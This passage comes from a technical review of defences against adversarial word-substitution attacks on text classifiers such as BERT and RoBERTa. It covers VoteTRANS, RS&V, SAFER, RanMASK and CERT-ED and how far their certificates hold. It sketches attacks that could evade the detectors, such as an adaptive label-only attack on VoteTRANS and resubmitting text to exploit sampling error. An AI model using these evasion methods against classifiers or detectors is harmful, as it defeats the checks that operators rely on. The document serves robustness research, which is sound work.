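| Label-only | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

Replaying overstated FGWS's accuracy by 27 to 34 points. Wang and colleagues suggest the attacks evaded FGWS by choosing common words. RS&V lost at most 3.7 points, and its accuracy under the label-only attack rose slightly.

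The last row directly tests the label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues on a randomised text defence. Under this attack, RS&V's accuracy is 89.4%, close to its 91.3% on ordinary texts. But the attack was surprisingly weak even without a defence. It left the undefended network with 41.9% accuracy, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues had reduced the same type of network to 1.0% on AG's News. For BERT, the figures are 62.0% and 5.8%. The two groups may have used different synonyms or limits. Whatever the reason, an attack this weak against undefended models is a poor test of RS&V.

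The score-based results are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say RS&V is strong because its "uncertainty" makes it harder for the attacker to find good substitutes. That is the effect of gradient masking. RS&V makes new copies for every query, and they do not describe an attack that repeats queries to average out the noise. Some of the protection could still be real, because replacing most of the words probably removes many of the attacker's choices. A fixed-seed test, like the one AdvFooler needs, would help separate the two effects.

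### VoteTRANS

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) uses majority votes to detect attacks. It takes one word of the input at a time, replaces it with each of its synonyms and classifies all the resulting texts. It reports an attack if the majority label for any word differs from the input's label, or if the vote is tied. It can also count votes from a second classifier, such as RoBERTa. The method needs only predicted labels and no training.

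The main tests of VoteTRANS reused texts that had been altered to fool undefended models. With RoBERTa's votes, VoteTRANS caught 99.2% of the texts that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network on AG's News, and 98.8% on IMDB. It did worse on short reviews attacked with BAE, catching only 60.8% of them when it used PWWS's synonyms to look for BAE's substitutions.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues also ran PWWS against the classifier and detector together. Its success rate fell from 88.8% to 0.4% on AG's News and from 100% to 4.3% on IMDB. In the replayed test, the texts that escaped detection amount to a success rate of about 0.7% on AG's News and 1.2% on IMDB. Knowing about the detector seems to have helped the attacker on IMDB but not on AG's News, although the two tests may have used different versions of VoteTRANS.

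The paper gives few details of the second test. VoteTRANS outputs only a yes or no, so if PWWS kept following the classifier's probability, it had no guidance on how to avoid detection. The low success rates would then be weak evidence of how an attack designed to evade VoteTRANS would perform.

VoteTRANS relies on attacked texts being close enough to the boundary that changing one word brings back the correct label. Another result in the paper suggests that it works less well when they are further away. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For PWWS attacks on AG's News, VoteTRANS's F1 was about 95%, but it was 79.2% for attacked texts that the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence. An attacker might therefore do better by continuing to replace words after the label has changed.

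A label-only attack would suit this purpose, since the attacker could count a text as successful only if the label is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. The heavily altered starting text might meet both conditions, and the attacker could then restore words until one condition failed. With RoBERTa, VoteTRANS takes an average of 1.42 seconds per AG's News text, so testing this with 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 texts would take about 16 days if the queries ran one after another.

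### The Word-Variant Voting Model

The newest of the three detectors had the weakest test. In *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, El Lel and colleagues (2025) first built a defence that replaces about a third of a text's words with random words from the dataset, whether or not they are synonyms, and averages the predictions for nine such copies. Their Word-Variant Voting Model then feeds the outputs of this defence, FGWS and RS&V into a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each one.

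The researchers attacked undefended models with PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, then passed the altered reviews to the defences. No attack queried a defended system, so there are no figures for such attacks to compare with the following averages. Restored accuracy is the share of attacked texts that the defence labels correctly.

| Defence | Average restored accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGWS | 70.3% |
| RS&V | 75.7% |
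| Random words from the dataset | 83.7% |
| Word-Variant Voting Model, best version | 93.2% |

For BERT on IMDB, PWWS reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 4.4%, and the random-word defence restored it to 93.0%. In most cases, the combined model did better on attacked reviews than the undefended classifier did on ordinary ones. El Lel and colleagues see this as evidence that the defences work well together. The combined model may instead have learned to detect these particular attacks, since its training data included texts from the same three attacks. With only two classes, a model that detects an attack can often correct the label by reversing it.

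The model also raises many false alarms. Its most precise version averaged 81.7% precision, so nearly one alarm in five was for a text that nobody had attacked.

The restored accuracies may reveal little about how a defence performs against an attacker who can query it. FGWS restored 70.3% here and 76 to 80% in the replayed tests by Wang and colleagues, but kept only 43 to 51% when their attacks could query it. El Lel and colleagues write that the randomness of RS&V "obfuscates the gradients", and count this as an advantage. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their random-word defence could adapt the attack to do more damage, and that weaknesses shared by the three component defences could let attacks past the combined model.

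## What a certificate proves about a voting classifier

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer on a given text, so unlike accuracy under attack, it doesn't depend on how good the attack was. SAFER and RanMASK provide certificates, and these are the best evidence that voting over random copies can make a classifier more robust and not just harder to attack.

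Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. For the same classifier and the same permitted edits,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Every certified text is truly robust, but some robust texts have no certificate. Every robust text also survives any attack, unless a randomised classifier returns the wrong label by chance.

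### Why a large margin is enough

Suppose the base classifier labels 85 of every 100 random copies of a review "positive" and 15 "negative", and an attacker's edits can change what it reads in at most 20 of those copies. It reads the same words as before in the other 80, so it gives them the same labels. Even if all 20 affected copies switched from "positive" to "negative", the majority vote would still be "positive", by 65 to 35.

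The attacker can move at most 20 votes from one class to the other, so a lead of more than 40 is safe. This holds however the attacker chose the words and whether or not the attacker could see any scores, and it would hold even if the company published the base classifier.

If the vote had started at 65 to 35, the worst case would be 45 to 55 and the review would not be certified. It might still be robust, because the 20 affected copies might not all switch.

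### SAFER's certificate

SAFER replaces every word with a random member of that word's perturbation set. Ye and colleagues certify a text if the leading class's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the most that any permitted rewording could change one class's share.

They calculate that largest change from the overlap between perturbation sets. Suppose the sets for "superb" and "grand" each contain 100 words and have 95 in common. If an attacker swaps one for the other, 95% of the random copies of the new text could equally well have come from the original. With four such swaps, the overlap is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. No class's share can then change by more than about 18.5 percentage points, so the leading class needs a lead of about twice that, or 37 points. For each word, the calculation uses the synonym with the smallest overlap.

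Many swaps have no effect on the exact vote. If a word's set contains every word linked to it by chains of synonyms, each of its synonyms has the same set. Random copies of the original and altered texts then follow the same distribution.

Larger sets therefore make certificates easier to obtain, but beyond some size, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs this gain. The table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

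| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT and sets of up to 100 words, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%, even though the attacker could replace every word in a review with a synonym. When Ye and colleagues attacked undefended BERT with TextFooler, its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. If TextFooler used the same synonyms as the certificate, undefended BERT was truly robust on at most 20.1% of reviews and SAFER on at least 87.35%. Hidden scores cannot explain this 67-point gap, because SAFER's figure doesn't come from an attack.

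On Amazon reviews, which have five classes, SAFER's certified accuracy fell to 24.9%, so it either misclassified or could not certify three-quarters of the reviews. The better of two earlier methods reached 14.0%. Both methods certify a single network without voting, by calculating the range of outputs that the permitted edits could produce. On IMDB, the better of the two reached 79.7% with a convolutional network, only 1.4 points below SAFER with the same type of network. With 1,250 test reviews, that difference could be chance. SAFER's main advantage on IMDB was that it also worked with BERT, to which the earlier methods did not apply.

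### RanMASK's certificate

RanMASK hides most of the words in each copy, so a copy is unaffected if all the words the attacker changed happen to be hidden. Take a text of h words with k left visible in each draw, and let d be the number of words the attacker changes. The share of draws that contain at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. In the worst case, every one of these draws switches from the right class to the same wrong one. The text is therefore certified for d changes if

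p − Δ > 0.5

where p is a lower bound on the right class's share of the votes for the original text.

An average AG's News text has about 43 words, and four of them stay visible at 90% masking. The table uses p = 0.95. Its last column uses a tighter bound, which the next part explains.

| Words changed, d | Δ | p − Δ | p − pΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
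| 5 | 0.402 | 0.548 | 0.568 |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.508 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.427 | 0.453 |

The text is certified for five changed words but not for six. Even a unanimous vote would certify at most six, because with seven changes more than half the draws contain a changed word.

At 5% masking, 41 of the 43 words stay visible. A single changed word then appears in 95% of draws and could in principle cut a unanimous vote to 5%, so the certificate covers no changes at all. In general, RanMASK can certify one changed word only if it hides more than half the text. With 5% masking and a majority vote, accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6%. The certificate and the attack result together show only that true robust accuracy against TextFooler's permitted edits is between 0% and about 68.6%.

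RanMASK's certificate covers changes to a limited number of words, but allows any replacement, including misspellings and words with the opposite meaning. SAFER's certificate covers changes to every word, but only if the attacker uses synonyms from SAFER's list. A high certified accuracy for SAFER therefore can't be compared directly with a small number of certified words for RanMASK.

### How β tightens the bound

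The conservative bound assumes that every draw containing a changed word had voted for the right class. Some of those draws may have been wrong before the attack, and the attacker gains nothing by changing them. Zeng and colleagues therefore define β as the share of these draws that voted for the right class on the original text, and replace the condition with

p − βΔ > 0.5

This is valid if β is known for the words the attacker changes, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found that it was almost the same as the overall vote share, and used the vote share instead. In the table, this raises the limit from five changed words to six.

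An average over random positions doesn't cover the worst case. Suppose a news item contains six words that reveal its topic, and the 5% of draws that vote wrongly all hide those six words. For these words, β is 1, not 0.95. If the attacker changes all six, the right class's share could fall to 0.485, although the calculation with β = 0.95 certifies the text. Setting β to 1 gives a weaker certificate, but it holds wherever the attacker makes the changes.

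### Are the published limits one word too high?

Zeng and colleagues report the median number of certified words, counting misclassified texts as failures. A median of five means that at least half the test texts are both classified correctly and certified for five changes. With RoBERTa as the base model, their highest median is five for AG's News, at 90% and 95% masking, and two for the short film reviews in SST2, at 70% and 80% masking.

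These figures are probably one too high, because the published algorithm increases d until the condition fails and then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. The effect is visible in the results at low masking rates. For a 43-word text at 40% masking, any given word appears in 60% of draws, so changing it could reduce even a unanimous vote to 40%. Yet the reported median at that rate is one changed word.

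*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) retested RanMASK on AG's News. The median number of changed words certified was 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5. The difference of one at all three rates is consistent with the error in the algorithm, but Huang and colleagues also trained their own models and used 4,000 draws instead of 5,000. The best-supported claim is therefore that RanMASK certifies at least half of AG's News texts against four changed words, and probably at least half of SST2 reviews against one.

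Four words are about a tenth of an average news item. Attackers in the 2021 benchmark could change about 13 words, so the certificate covers only a small part of the changes they could make.

### Insertions and deletions

Attackers can also add words, as BAE does. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. Zeng and colleagues had argued that RanMASK could in theory cover insertions by adding a blank marker to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word. But the defender doesn't know where the attacker will insert words, and the votes counted on the original text don't show how the classifier would vote on a version with blanks. Zeng and colleagues accept that RanMASK cannot certify against deletions.

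CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them, so each copy is shorter and doesn't show where the missing words were. It deletes each word independently with probability p_del and takes a majority vote. If an attacker substitutes r words, all r are missing from a share p_delʳ of the copies, so no class's share can change by more than 1 − p_delʳ. The certificate therefore covers the largest whole number r that satisfies

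p_delʳ ≥ 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

where μ₁ is a lower bound on the leading class's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With 90% deletion and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the text is certified for five edits.

The next table shows the median certified limits when each method hides or deletes 90% of the words. RanMASK's limits count substitutions only.

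| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 4 | 5 |

Neither method can certify more than six edits at this rate for texts of this length, even with a unanimous vote. Certifying more edits requires removing more words. For the emails, 95% deletion raised CERT-ED's median to ten edits without reducing clean accuracy below 97.8%. At 99%, the median was 25, but accuracy fell to 84.2%. IMDB reviews have much lower limits than emails of similar length, probably because a review's sentiment can depend on a few words.

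An edit-distance limit of six covers far more texts than a substitution limit of six, so Huang and colleagues also compared how many altered texts each certificate covers. On SatNews, CERT-ED covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy. On AG's News, RanMASK covered more at 90% certified accuracy because its limit was higher.

An operator can calculate such a certificate for an incoming message without knowing whether anyone has altered it. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker added two words to a spam email, and CERT-ED certified the label "spam" against up to three edits. The original email was only two edits away, so it would get the same label, barring a small chance of sampling error. The certificate doesn't show that the label is right.

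Huang and colleagues also examined Text-CRS, another framework meant to certify robustness to insertions and deletions. They found that its guarantees don't cover even one unrestricted edit in texts of more than two words.

### Certificates for search results

*RobustMask*, a preprint from December 2025, extends the method to models that rank documents for a search query. Its certificate proves that an attacker can't move a lower-ranked document into the top K results by changing up to a stated number of its words. The base model compares randomly masked copies of two documents at a time, and a vote decides which document is more relevant.

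The paper reports certificates for over 20% of candidates in the top ten, against changes to as much as 30% of their content, and says the masking lowered two standard measures of ranking quality by only 1 to 2%. The success rate of an attack called PRADA fell from 57.4% to 16.7%, but this result depends on the attack and does not prove robustness against stronger ones.

The 30% figure is surprisingly high. The conservative bound that applies to RanMASK can certify 30 changed words in a 100-word document only if each draw shows a single word, because with two words visible, 51% of draws would contain a changed one. *RobustMask* would therefore need a tighter bound to reach 30% with more than one word visible. If it gets that bound by averaging β over random positions, its certificate has the same weakness as RanMASK's.

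### What the vote contributes

These proofs require many random copies, but not necessarily a vote. The proof in Ye and colleagues' appendix covers any quantity between 0 and 1, so it would also apply if SAFER averaged the probabilities from its draws. One draw can change a vote share or an average probability only by a limited amount. Averaged logits, which Li and colleagues used in their main tests, have no such limit, so SAFER's certificate doesn't apply to that version.

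Voting can still certify more texts than averaging probabilities. Suppose every draw gives the right class a probability of 0.7, so the vote is unanimous and the mean is 0.7. If the attacker's edits can affect 40% of draws, the vote share stays at 0.6 or above and voting certifies the text, but the mean could fall to 0.42, so averaging would not. Averaging has the advantage when the draws that choose the right class are very confident and the others are only narrowly wrong. If 60% of draws give the right class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0.45, the vote share is 0.6 and the mean is 0.78.

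A unanimous vote can therefore both hide the scores and provide a large margin for a certificate. The more draws an attacker can affect, the more of that margin an attack can remove. SAFER at its usual settings and RanMASK at 90% masking limit the number of affected draws enough to certify many texts, but RanMASK at 5% masking doesn't.

### Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack

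SAFER's results seem to break the rule that accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, but Moon and colleagues measured only 23.8% accuracy for SAFER with BERT under TextFooler on the same dataset.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because they apply to different conditions. TextFooler doesn't choose its substitutes from SAFER's list of synonyms, and one word from outside that list voids the certificate. Moon and colleagues may also have used a single draw, in which case they weren't testing the majority vote. An operator can learn little from the 87.35% figure about an attacker who uses a larger thesaurus.

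Zeng and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker uses. RanMASK and CERT-ED don't need this assumption, but their certificates cover only a limited number of edits. To compare a certificate with an attack fairly, a tester would have to limit the attacker to the synonyms or number of edits that the certificate covers, and run the attack on the voting classifier itself.

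The attack results in the CERT-ED paper show why the certificates are useful. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, every attack on RanMASK and CERT-ED with CLARE, a method that can insert words as well as replace them, ran out of time, so accuracy under attack was the same as clean accuracy, 91.2% for RanMASK and 93.2% for CERT-ED. The time limit did not affect the certificates, which covered a median of four substitutions for RanMASK and five edits for CERT-ED.

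### Sampling error

A certificate describes the exact vote over all possible random copies of a text, which are too many to count. Researchers therefore estimate the vote from a sample and subtract a margin for error. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies of each text and accepted a 1% chance of a false certificate. With two classes, this requires a lead 4.6 percentage points larger than an exact count would. With 100 copies, the lead would have to be 33 points larger.

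Zeng and colleagues also used 5,000 draws but accepted a 5% chance of error. If 4,750 of the 5,000 draws are correct, the lower bound on the vote share is about 0.945, which certifies five changed words in the 43-word example under the conservative bound. If 95 of 100 draws are correct, the lower bound is about 0.90, which certifies four.

The number of draws also matters when the classifier is in use. In the 43-word example, the right class's share could fall to 0.548 after five changes. A vote over 5,000 draws would almost never misclassify such a text, but a vote over 100 draws, the number used in the attack tests, could be wrong about 14% of the time. An attacker who keeps resubmitting the text would eventually get the wrong answer, even though the certificate for the exact vote is valid.

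### Why RSMI's guarantee doesn't cover word changes

RSMI's theorem limits how far the numbers that represent a text inside the network may move, not how many words may change. Altering the text may move those numbers past the limit.

The standard formula for a single noise layer shows how easily a few word substitutions could move a text outside the certified region. With noise of σ = 0.4 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the guarantee covers a distance of 0.93. If each of four replacements moved its word's vector by 0.6, the text as a whole would move by 0.6 × √4, or 1.2, which is beyond that distance. RSMI might still classify the text correctly, but this would have to be tested.

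To turn the theorem into a certificate for word changes, someone would have to find the largest distance any permitted set of replacements could move the text and show that this distance is within the limit. Moon and colleagues did not do this and left certified robustness for text to future work.
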